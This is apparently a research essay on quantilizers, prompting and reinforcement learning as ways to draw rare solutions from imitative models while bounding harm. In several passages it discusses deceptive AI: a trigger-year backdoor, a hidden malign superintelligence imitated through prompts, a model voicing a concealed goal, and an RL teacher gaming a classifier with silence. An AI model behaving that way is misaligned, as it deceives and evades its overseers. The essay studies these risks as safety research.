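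The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, works on a related problem it calls low-probability estimation, which is finding the chance of a defined catastrophe too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on tiny language models with about a million parameters. The "catastrophe" was the model choosing one particular word as its top prediction for the next word. The researchers ran each model a billion times to find the true probability, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods were limited to only about 100,000 runs.

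The most accurate method was importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for the resulting bias. A second method split the model's final internal state from each run into two parts and recombined the parts from different runs, so that n runs yielded n² artificial states to check. It was less accurate than importance sampling, but both clearly beat ordinary sampling. These methods can estimate a harm mass of one in a billion with a ten-thousandth of the runs that ordinary sampling would need, at least in toy models with very simple inputs.

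Hilton doubts that importance sampling will be enough for more capable systems, because it works only if someone can find inputs that trigger the harm. For example, a model might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032, and testers might be unable to trigger the harm with a faked newspaper. Examining the model's internal workings could in principle reveal such a trigger without anyone activating it. The group has since turned to theory, and conjectures that analyzing a model's structure can estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well.

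Both lines of work must define the harm in advance. The safety bound holds even for harms that nobody has thought of, but a designer who uses one of these estimates for h gets a bound only on the estimated harm.

Inspecting the solutions avoids part of this problem. The chemist was unlikely to have the 3,000 harmless solutions needed to limit the risk to 0.1 percent, but a model can keep producing solutions. At a success mass of 1 in 10,000, getting 3,000 solutions would take 30 million samples, about 23 times the 1.28 million that Brown and colleagues drew from one model on 128 problems. At a success mass of one in a million, it would take three billion. Someone would still have to read all 3,000 solutions and recognize any harm in them.

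## Asking a model to imitate a more capable person

A language model that solves a task once in a million outputs needs about three million samples to solve it reliably. Changing whom the model imitates may take less computation. The training text includes the work of brilliant people, so a prompt that describes a brilliant author makes brilliant work a more likely continuation. If the described author solves the task once in a thousand attempts, three thousand samples are enough.

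The AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn examines this idea in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A quantilizer needs a base distribution that people trust, and nobody knows how to write one down. Jermyn substitutes a model trained on human text and prompts it with a statement that the author is a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model then writes that person's plan. This can go wrong even with one sample, because people who wrongly believe they are good would introduce themselves the same way.

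A single sample is about as safe and as useful as a plan from a random good person. It is very unlikely to describe a way to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. If the prompt adds that the author is extremely capable, the output can reach the level of the best human experts, at somewhat greater risk. For example, Jermyn imagines a biologist whose valuable invention also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely, a danger real biologists pose too.

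To get beyond that level, the system has to draw many samples and keep the best. That sample might be the work of a biologist more capable than anyone alive, a real biologist on their best day, or a deceptive AI that the model is portraying as it pretends to be a biologist. Jermyn adds that selection takes a lot of computing power, since a thousand samples provide only about ten bits of selection, and suspects that this power would be better used to train a bigger model for longer. The post concludes that quantilizing does little to make generative models more useful for safety.

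One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems not based on human behavior, and only when the training distribution is safe and the task requires little filtering. They expected the statistical tradeoff to matter less than the possibility that the training distribution is unsafe. The developer might be able to do the filtering computation only once, by training a second "student" model on the filtered outputs. But a perfect student would reproduce the quantilizer's distribution, so it would have the same multiplier.

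### What a prompt costs

Let D be the distribution of outputs from people who attempt the task, and let E be the condition that the prompt adds, such as an exceptionally able author. Write e for the probability of E under D. By the definition of conditional probability,

D(a | E) = D(a and E)/e ≤ D(a)/e.

A prompt can therefore make an output up to 1/e times as likely, just as a quantilizer with q = e can. If the system then keeps only the top fraction q of the prompted outputs, the two factors multiply:

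Q(a) ≤ D(a | E)/q ≤ D(a)/(eq).

Suppose one chemist in a thousand is exceptional, and exceptional chemists find a working drug once in a thousand attempts. Prompting for such a chemist and then quantilizing with q = 0.001 gives a multiplier of up to a million relative to chemists in general, which is no better than quantilizing over all chemists with q = 0.000001.

No prompt can bring the multiplier below 1/p, because that is the minimum for any policy that reliably solves the task. A prompt can raise the multiplier, though. If exceptional chemists produce only half of the solutions, the quantilizer leaves out the other half and its multiplier can reach two million.

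In a brief note in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Carey (2021) treats models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers with q equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt, which makes any guarantee very weak. Taken literally, this makes q absurdly small. If each word of a 50-word prompt had a one in ten chance of following the words before it, q would be 10⁻⁵⁰. Most of that improbability comes from the topic and wording, which have little to do with harm. That part disappears if the designer compares the system with people writing about the same task instead of with all text, but then the designer needs evidence that those people are safe.

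A prompt can still improve the safety bound if it reduces the probability of harm by a larger factor than the probability of success. If these probabilities after the prompt are h′ and p′, the bound for a reliable quantilizer is h′/p′. Suppose half of all chemists are careful, the careless half cause nearly all the catastrophes, and both halves find drugs equally often. Asking for a careful chemist then removes almost all the harm without changing the probability of success. Asking for a brilliant chemist might worsen the bound if brilliant chemists are also better at making dangerous molecules. The prompt's effect depends on which authors the model has learned to associate with rare, excellent work.

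### Who wrote the rare answer

Those authors may not be human. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the text a model imitates comes from AI systems that give a certain excellent answer one time in ten, while people give it one time in a million. The two sources contribute

- AI systems: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001
- people: 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001

so AI systems account for about 99 percent of the probability of that answer. For an everyday answer that people and AI systems give equally often, the AI share is only 0.1 percent, and a designer who inspected typical outputs would see almost nothing but imitations of people.

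The success rate would also be misleading, because nearly all of the improvement over people comes from AI systems the designer had no reason to trust. The model gives the answer about once in 10,000 outputs, 100 times as often as people do, so the required multiplier seems to have fallen from a million to 10,000. The safety bound still holds relative to the whole mixture, but the mixture's expected harm now includes any harm the AI systems do. A long record of careful human chemistry is no evidence that their answers are harmless, though they may be.

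*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses chess to illustrate the problem. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from a pair of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, asking a model for better work therefore becomes more likely to make it imitate an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about requests for work that people are unlikely to produce at all, such as a complete solution to making advanced AI safe. A model that predicts text well has to account for every way such a document could come to exist, including the possibility that a malign superintelligence wrote it to manipulate its readers. The training data need not contain any text by such a system, as long as the model assigns some probability to its existence. The model does not have to be superintelligent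 itself, either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human expert who is trying hard to do whatever a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust.

This limits how unlikely a prompt can safely be. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a hidden superintelligence that could fake any evidence the prompt describes. If people would bring about the described situation only once in a million times, there is again a 99 percent probability that the superintelligence is the explanation. Adding details to the prompt will not help if the superintelligence could fake those as well.

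Some evidence suggests that models infer what kind of author they are imitating. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer", although its later training may have encouraged this. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a chatbot as a character simulated by a predictive model, and collect more evidence for this view. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect goes away if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because the code no longer suggests a malicious author.

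In another test, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about concealing a secret goal. The model then described a plan to make paperclips, which is a stock example of a rogue AI's goal. The model's training is very unlikely to have rewarded this goal. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains chatbots, but these cases suggest that a few words of context can bring out an AI character from the training text.

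### How much of the web is AI-written

A figure of 0.1 percent is far too low for recent web text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train language models. They estimate that about 24 percent of webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

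Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English-language pages from July 2026, but on over a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT. They counted the pages that a single detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for detectors' mistakes, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies' estimates. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the share of new English-language articles that are mainly AI-generated has stayed at around half since early 2025.

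With an AI share of 24 percent and the other numbers unchanged, AI systems would produce 99.997 percent of the instances of the rare answer. Even if they found it only three times in a million, they would produce about half. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because they are based on pages instead of words and include human writing that an AI has edited, and because developers filter what they collect.

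But the filtering would have to be extremely thorough. In the original example, people account for at least half of the rare answers only if AI-written text makes up no more than about one part in 100,000. Choosing reputable sources wouldn't remove enough of it. Visokay and colleagues put the AI-written share at 11.6 percent on the web's most central sites, and Bestvater and colleagues found about 1 percent on .edu and .gov pages.

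### Keeping the model on human authors

Hubinger and colleagues still consider careful prompting the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of a predictive model. One proposal is to train only on text from before powerful AI existed, which makes an AI author much less likely but leaves out recent knowledge. Another is to label every training document with its date and web address. A prompt could then use the same labels to specify a reliable source and date, instead of claiming them in the text.

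Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues object that the filter would have to be nearly perfect, that nobody knows exactly what rule a model would learn from filtered data, and that a superintelligence could still influence what people write.

Prompts could instead describe a world in which AI has made little progress, perhaps because a disaster destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But each unlikely detail makes e smaller and brings the prompt closer to the point where a hidden AI is the better explanation. Splitting a project into parts avoids some of this, since people are more likely to produce a year's worth of research in a year than a decade's worth. The parts have to run separately, because a prompt that already contains a lot of unexplained research also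 suggests a hidden AI. If each run independently has a one in a thousand chance of imitating a deceptive AI, a thousand runs will produce one such imitation on average.

The simplest proposal is to ask for no more capability than the model can deliver, because asking for more adds risk without any benefit. A designer can try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the results no longer improve. Hubinger and colleagues think prompting cannot safely produce work beyond the reach of any conceivable human society. A drug that a chemist finds once in a million attempts is within human reach, so prompting might work for it if AI authors were rare enough.

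Evan Hubinger revisited these arguments in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). As the earlier paper expected, training purely on prediction has so far produced predictors rather than agents with goals of their own. But Hubinger still expects the mix of characters that models play to shift as the models improve. Further training on results discourages a weak model from playing a superintelligent AI, because it plays that character badly, but favors the character once a model can play it well.

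If AI characters are unavoidable, developers can try to make them better behaved. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's initial training text reduced its rate of misaligned behavior from 45 percent to 9 percent. This drop shows that the training text matters a great deal, but 9 percent is still far too high when a quantilizer can multiply the probability of harm by up to a million.

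### Imitators that are too certain or too uncertain

A designer could avoid the question of authorship by training a model only on records of one trusted chemist. But a very accurate model may leave nothing to select from. If it predicts the chemist's next proposal with 99.9999 percent confidence, all other proposals together have a probability of one in a million, so even a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will choose the predicted one at least 99.9 percent of the time. Part of the randomness in saying that the chemist succeeds once in a million attempts is our own ignorance of what they are about to think of.

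The designer can restore some variety by changing the simulated circumstances, for instance by reordering a list of options or having the chemist think of a random word first. This works if the change is irrelevant to the decision. Simulating a warmer room is harmless when the question is about molecules, but leads to worse decisions about whether to wear a jacket.

A less accurate model produces a wide variety of actions, but some of them are modeling errors that a quantilizer with a tiny q can single out. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to pressing a button that the chemist would never press. A quantilizer that sometimes presses the button can stay within its cap relative to the model, but its multiplier relative to the chemist is infinite.

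*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for the method commonly used to train chatbots. The training rewards a high score but penalizes the policy's KL divergence from a base model that imitates people. The paper points out that even if the policy and the person each have a small divergence from the model, the policy's divergence from the person can be large. In the button example, a policy that copies the model has zero divergence from it, and the chemist's divergence from the model is about 0.001. But the policy's divergence from the chemist is infinite, because the policy sometimes does something the chemist never does.

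### Why more demonstrations may not help

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could be generating the person's actions. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length, then updates the weights using the person's recorded behavior.

Any program that has predicted the person well can be changed so that, once some new event happens, it switches to behavior that earns a nearly perfect score. Until that event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the change adds Δ bits to the program's length, the altered version keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Once the event happens, an optimizer can adopt the altered behavior permanently with a total divergence of at most about Δ bits, even though the trusted person might never have acted that way.

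Δ is small if both the score and the event are simple to describe. At Δ = 20, the imitator gives the switch a probability of roughly one in a million, about the same as for one of the chemist's working drugs. If the score ranked the switch highest, it could then take up the whole fraction that a quantilizer with q = 0.000001 keeps.

More demonstrations help only by using up the simple unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

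No real system can run this ideal imitator, so researchers also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B. One copy of the model played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent's reward was how positive a separate classifier rated the student's replies. The agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation, where 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability.

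When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns, after which silence was a likely continuation and added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit, so a small average divergence per word is little reassurance. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained base model to be the better teacher in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 percent with the 20-nat agents.

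Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was much further from real teachers than from the model imitating them. Their claim is a guess about human behavior, and the result was rude but not catastrophic. Still, the experiment shows that an optimizer can find simple behavior to which an imitator assigns some probability, then continue it while diverging little further from the imitator.

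### Limits of penalties for leaving the base

KL penalties have another weakness because they limit an average, while a quantilizer limits the largest increase in any output's probability. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scoring errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the base model and be no more useful than it.

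Suppose again that the chance of an error above z is 1/z². Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by at least 10 with a divergence of only about 0.01 nats, but its multiplier is 100,000. A quantilizer with a multiplier of 10 could produce these errors at most once in ten million outputs. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found mostly light tails, so this failure may not affect current scorers.

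A limit on total variation distance is weaker still. It caps how much probability a policy can move from some outputs to others, so a limit of 0.01 lets the policy move 1 percent of its probability to the highest-scoring action, however rare that action is in the base distribution. Cohen and colleagues show that such a limit fails even when the base distribution comes from the trusted person rather than a model.

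A KL penalty can't fix a bad mixture of authors, even when it works as intended. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under the penalty is the base distribution with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score. This kind of training is therefore a form of conditioning, much like a prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this result to a checker that gives full marks to some wrong answers. All accepted answers get the same score, so their probabilities rise by the same factor, and the share of wrong answers among them stays the same as in the base model. By the same reasoning, if 99 percent of the base model's rare solutions are imitations of AI systems, 99 percent of the trained policy's will be too.

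The strength of the penalty is also hard to set, especially if the overseer can't recognize cheating, as *MONA* (2025) points out. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any KL penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and one that exploits a flawed reward. In two of four small simulated worlds, no weight did so in any of ten training runs. A penalty strong enough to rule out the cheating policy there also ruled out the real improvement.

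### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, which the designer can make very likely, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take any given action.

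This would also repair the quantilizer's guarantee, because if a policy makes no action more than m times as likely as the cautious imitator does, it also makes no action more than m times as likely as the person does. The imitator should ask for help less often over time, since the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite. But nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend approximating it with a group of ordinary models where a catastrophe is possible.

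Such an imitator would also be least useful when solutions are rare. If the chemist has never proposed anything like the working drug, some plausible explanation of their behavior will probably imply that they never would. The imitator then gives the drug almost no probability and hands the decision back to the chemist, who finds it once in a million attempts.

In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can often judge results well beyond what they would do themselves. They would reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would not have thought of some of the steps. This is clearly right for chess, as it was for move 37 in Go, because only the result matters. But a cure for malaria can have side effects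 that a score for curing the disease leaves out.

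## Stronger base distributions built from more human effort or from earlier rounds

A prompt can only select among the writers a model has already learned to imitate. A designer could instead make the rare solution more likely under the base distribution, either by giving the people whose behavior it describes more time, tools or colleagues, or by using the behavior that one quantilizer selects as the base for the next. In both cases the safety bound still holds relative to the new base, but behavior drawn from that base may be more harmful than behavior drawn from the old one.

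### A thousand chemists instead of one

Suppose n chemists attempt the same task independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np when np is small. If people act on every proposal, the chance of a catastrophe is close to nh for the same reason. The ratio of harm to success is then nh/np = h/p, the same as for one chemist.

With a thousand chemists, the chance of success rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million. A quantilizer that treats the whole group's work as one action needs a multiplier of only a thousand. But the bound on its risk of catastrophe is still 0.1 percent, because the base distribution is now a thousand times more likely to produce a catastrophe. Very large groups are worse, because the chance of success levels off near 1 while the chance of catastrophe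 keeps rising. Three million chemists succeed 95 percent of the time and cause a catastrophe about 0.3 percent of the time.

The ratio can improve if a proposal does no harm until someone acts on it. A molecule on paper is usually harmless, so a reviewer can read all thousand proposals first. If the reviewer blocks 99 percent of the catastrophic ones and none of the safe ones, the bound falls to 0.001 percent. But the reviewer has to recognize the harm, and the cost bound was appealing partly because nobody had to. Review also comes too late if the attempt itself is dangerous, for instance because of an experiment the chemist runs along the way.

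Extra effort can also raise the probability of a solution more than it raises the probability of harm. Suppose the drug depends on two insights, each of which occurs to one chemist in a thousand. A chemist working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of having both. In a group of a thousand who share their notes, each insight occurs to someone about 63 percent of the time, so the group has both about 40 percent of the time. A thousand times the effort makes success 400,000 times as likely, while a catastrophe that requires only one careless person becomes a thousand times as likely.

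But sharing notes also helps people combine dangerous ideas. Suppose the catastrophe also depends on two ideas, each of which occurs to about one chemist in 32,000. The group then has both ideas about 0.1 percent of the time, and h/p is worse than for one chemist.

| Base distribution | Success mass | Harm mass | h/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chemist | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| 1,000 working separately, every proposal carried out | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
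| 1,000 working separately, reviewer blocks 99% of catastrophes | 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 0.001% |
| 1,000 sharing notes, catastrophe needs one careless person | 40% | 1 in a million | 0.00025% |
| 1,000 sharing notes, catastrophe needs two ideas | 40% | 0.1% | 0.24% |

### Dividing a problem among copies of a person

*Factored cognition* means splitting a problem into pieces that people can solve without understanding the whole. For example, a programmer solving a puzzle about primes may need a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and someone who hasn't seen the puzzle could write that part in ten minutes.

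Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an idealized version in 2016. A person answers a question with help from a machine that perfectly imitates how that same person, also equipped with the machine, would answer any further question. Each imitated copy can consult more copies, which produces a tree of consultations. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

If each copy asks ten questions and the tree goes six levels down, it contains about 1.1 million consultations. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a disastrous answer, and one such answer anywhere ruins the result. The risk is then about 0.1 percent, the same as for a million separate attempts. Copies higher up may catch some bad answers, but they will tend to overlook the same mistakes because they are copies of the same person.

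Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, discusses the limits of such trees in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. For a tree to be safe, the people in it would have to follow restrictions, such as never simulating an unrestricted search through a large space of hypotheses, and nobody has written down a full list of these restrictions. A human also has to be able to understand every step, so a safe tree could not use concepts that only a machine has formed.

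Carey finds some consolation in projects of this kind, because exact imitation of people keeps its guarantee even when hidden harms and benefits have no limit. But Carey thinks they basically produce faster thought rather than better thought. Speed may be enough for a one-in-a-million task, since a million chemists working in parallel have a 63 percent chance of finding the drug, if someone can recognize it. Speed does not help when the chemist would never think of the solution, however long they worked. The group that shares its notes is somewhere in between, because it often reaches a combination of ideas that its members almost never reach alone.

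Using such a tree as a base also requires safety evidence from whole trees, because a good safety record for individuals does not show that their combined answers are safe. By the rule of three, bounding a tree's risk at 0.1 percent takes 3,000 harmless runs. At 1.1 million consultations per run, that is more than three billion consultations, about as many as the harmless attempts the chemist needed.

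### The top hundredth of the top hundredth

Suppose a designer quantilizes over human behavior, trains a new model to copy the result exactly, and then quantilizes over that model with the same ranking and q.

After the first round, every action the quantilizer keeps has probability D(a)/q. The second quantilizer goes down the same ranking until these new probabilities add up to q. Since each of them is the human probability divided by q, the human probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to q × q = q². It then divides by q once more, so each action it keeps has probability

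(D(a)/q)/q = D(a)/q².

This is exactly what a single quantilizer with q² would do with the original human base. Repeating the argument shows that k rounds are equivalent to one quantilizer with a fraction of qᵏ and a multiplier of 1/qᵏ. (Splitting an action at the cutoff, as before, makes the totals come out exactly.)

Three rounds at 1 percent therefore have a multiplier of 100 × 100 × 100, or a million. For the chemist, the bound on the risk of catastrophe rises from one in a billion to one in 10 million after the first round, one in 100,000 after the second and one in 1,000 after the third. Each round looks like a modest change from the one before it, but together they depart from human behavior as much as selecting the top millionth directly would. If the designer changes the score between rounds, the multiplier is still at most 1/qᵏ, but the result may no longer have the highest score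 possible with that multiplier.

Rounds can save a great deal of computation. Collecting 1,000 examples from the top millionth directly takes about a billion draws, while three rounds that each collect 1,000 examples from the top hundredth take about 300,000. But if one draw in a million is a solution, the first 100,000 draws have only about a 10 percent chance of containing any. If they contain none, a real model trained on the best 1,000 failures could not reach a solution by copying them exactly and would have to generalize from them. The saving therefore depends on a score that measures partial progress and a model that departs from its examples in useful ways, and some of those departures may be things no person would do.

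A designer can restart the guarantee at any round by showing that the new base is safe. Suppose people examine three million outputs from the second round and find no harm. The rule of three then limits the harm mass of that base to one in a million instead of one in 100,000, and the bound for the third round improves from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. Without such evidence, the bound stays at 0.1 percent even if the designer calls the new model the base distribution.

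### Raising the target as a model improves

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes a practical version of these rounds. A model first learns from recordings of people doing a task, each labeled with the reward it earned. The designer then asks the model for attempts at the 95th percentile of the rewards seen so far and adds those attempts to the training data. As the attempts improve, the 95th percentile rises, and the same request produces better work. The post calls this a quantilizer, and we can treat it as having q = 0.05.

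The hope is that new behavior appears gradually. A model trained on honest human behavior would at first rate a deceptive strategy as abnormal, even if it earned a high reward, so the strategy might take many updates to become common. People could notice the first clumsy attempts and give them low rewards. But the post warns that if the model runs long enough, it could come to rate breaking vases or deceiving people as both normal and well rewarded. The post suggests taking a fixed share of the training data from humans, such as 50 percent, as one safeguard.

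Keeping half the data human slows the drift very little. Let s be the share of the data that comes from the model's own latest attempts. For an action that always ranks at the top, each round changes the multiplier as follows, until the action takes up the whole selected fraction:

new multiplier = (1 − s + s × old multiplier)/q.

If the model trains only on its own attempts, the multiplier is 20 after one round, then 400, 8,000, 160,000 and 3.2 million. If half the data is human, it is 20, then 210, 2,110, 21,110, 211,110 and 2.1 million. The human data delays passing a million by only one round, from the fifth to the sixth, because the best human attempts are too few to make up much of the top 5 percent. The multiplier stops growing only if s, the model's share of the data, is smaller than q. If that share is 2.5 percent, for example, the multiplier levels off at 39, which is far too small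 for a one-in-a-million task.

The proposal's author also raised it in the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. The suggestion was to ask for the work of a pretty good biologist and let the model's standard for "pretty good" rise over time. Jermyn replied that all of a quantilizer's guarantees involve the same tradeoff between power and safety. He thought a gradual path was better than asking for superhuman work directly, and that it might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI. But he did not find this very comforting, since a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

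Tomek Korbak, who works on AI control at the UK's AI Security Institute, pointed out that training a model on its own outputs without real rewards should not change the model on average. This corresponds to q = 1, where the new base distribution equals the old one. The improvement comes from rewards and an environment outside the model.

### Recursive quantilizers

In the online proposal, people supply a fixed score. Demski wanted a system that could also improve its score and its base distribution, because people cannot specify either perfectly. *Learning Normativity* (2020) presented the first formal model, and *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) revised it.

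The revised design selects among question-answering systems. These systems can answer ordinary questions as well as "What is a safe distribution of question-answering systems to choose from?" and "How should we score them?" People supply the first base distribution and the first score, and a quantilizer uses them to produce a distribution of better systems. The next round draws two systems independently from this distribution, takes a new base distribution from one and a new score from the other, and quantilizes again. This continues until another round makes no difference. In the practical version, a trained model approximates each round's result to keep the computation manageable.

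Building on earlier rounds is attractive because later systems can interpret human feedback more intelligently than the first score does. People's literal feedback still shapes the first round, so the final result always depends on it. The earlier model's starting point was also a problem, because a malign system in the first round could select harmless-looking successors with subtle flaws and then disappear. People who searched the final distribution for malign systems would then find nothing to remove.

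Demski lists several reasons to doubt that quantilizers are the right foundation. The most direct is that a risk of c/q in one round grows with every further round until no bound is left. Better scores and bases might offset this by making each round safer than the last. If the first round carried a risk of 0.1 percent and each later round half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 0.2 percent. But with q = 0.01, the next round's bound is 100 times the harm mass of its base. Halving the bound would therefore require a base whose harm mass is 1/200 of the previous round's bound, even though a system from that round proposed that base. Demski knows of no argument that the improvement would be so large.

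Random choice is also more dangerous over repeated rounds than in a single decision. If one draw produces a poor score, the next round uses it to select a poor system, which then supplies the base or the score for another round. The design doesn't guarantee that a later round will correct the error.

Demski's other main argument is that for every system in the starting base that fits the human data and has the intended values, there may be many equally coherent ones with different values. If a broad random base contains more of these dangerous systems than good ones, c exceeds the small q needed to find a good one, so the bound c/q is above 100 percent and therefore vacuous from the first round. This is the same h/p problem applied to choosing an AI system instead of a drug.

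Demski has further doubts about the design as a model of reasoning. It has to rebuild the standard for good reasoning in each round, so its judgments might vary enough between rounds for someone to exploit them with a series of bets. It also selects one system at a time, although a collection of experts with different specialties might understand the world better.

A commenter on the post proposed drawing only small modifications of a system that is already trustworthy. The base then has to make catastrophic modifications rare, which is easier than making good systems common among random ones. But "small" is hard to define. A change that leaves nearly every answer unchanged might still alter the score so that the next system favors a disastrous change. The commenter also suggested stopping unless each new system is better than its predecessor and has, for example, at most half its predecessor's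 chance of catastrophe. But earlier systems would have to estimate that chance, and a single bad estimate could be catastrophic.

A reviewer doubted that people can give good feedback on questions this far removed from the original task, such as how to judge a method for judging scores. Demski agreed this was a significant barrier but hoped the system could generalize from feedback on the first few levels.

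### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Developers already train models in repeated rounds of selection. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts math or programming problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training produces solutions that the original model could not find or only makes solutions it could already find more common.

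In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The trained models' reasoning was also fairly likely under the base models. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because the base model solved 25 of the hardest grade-school problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its answers had sound reasoning.

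*What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same reversal in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Training raised its success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally and where the trained model commits to an approach that fails. An exact quantilizer that scored answers as right or wrong would keep those solutions, because it would raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

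Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why ordinary training struggles with rare solutions. A common algorithm samples a group of answers to each problem and computes each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and training makes it much more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their rewards. If the model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, about one group in 62,500 would contain a correct answer.

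In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues therefore found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to a few of them, and then continued reinforcement learning. Across five models, ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while training with the teacher's solutions raised it by 9.8 points. For the safety bound, this amounts to adding the teacher to the base distribution, and evidence about the original base does not cover the teacher.

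Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a much larger gain without a teacher. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game, into programming puzzles with a new syntax that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with four billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help, for the reason Cai and colleagues give.

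Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests its programs passed. The model began to improve, but fully correct programs remained very rare. When the researchers switched back to the strict reward, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, then jumped to nearly 100 percent.

| Training and model | Attempts per problem | Solved by base model | Solved after training |
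|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Qwen3-14B (*What Broke & Why*) | 64 | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary, average of five models (Cai and colleagues) | 256 | – | 0.5 points lower |
| With teacher's examples, average of five models (Cai and colleagues) | 256 | – | 9.8 points higher |
| Partial credit, then pass or fail, Qwen3-4B (Sun and colleagues) | 128 | 0% | about 100% |

The base model may still have had a small chance of solving the Manufactoria puzzles. It failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, which by the rule of three puts its average success probability below about 1 in 4,300. At the default settings, the 450 steps involved about 346,000 attempts, so a solution with a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt would probably have appeared a few times. The partial-credit stage may also have made such solutions more common before the strict stage began.

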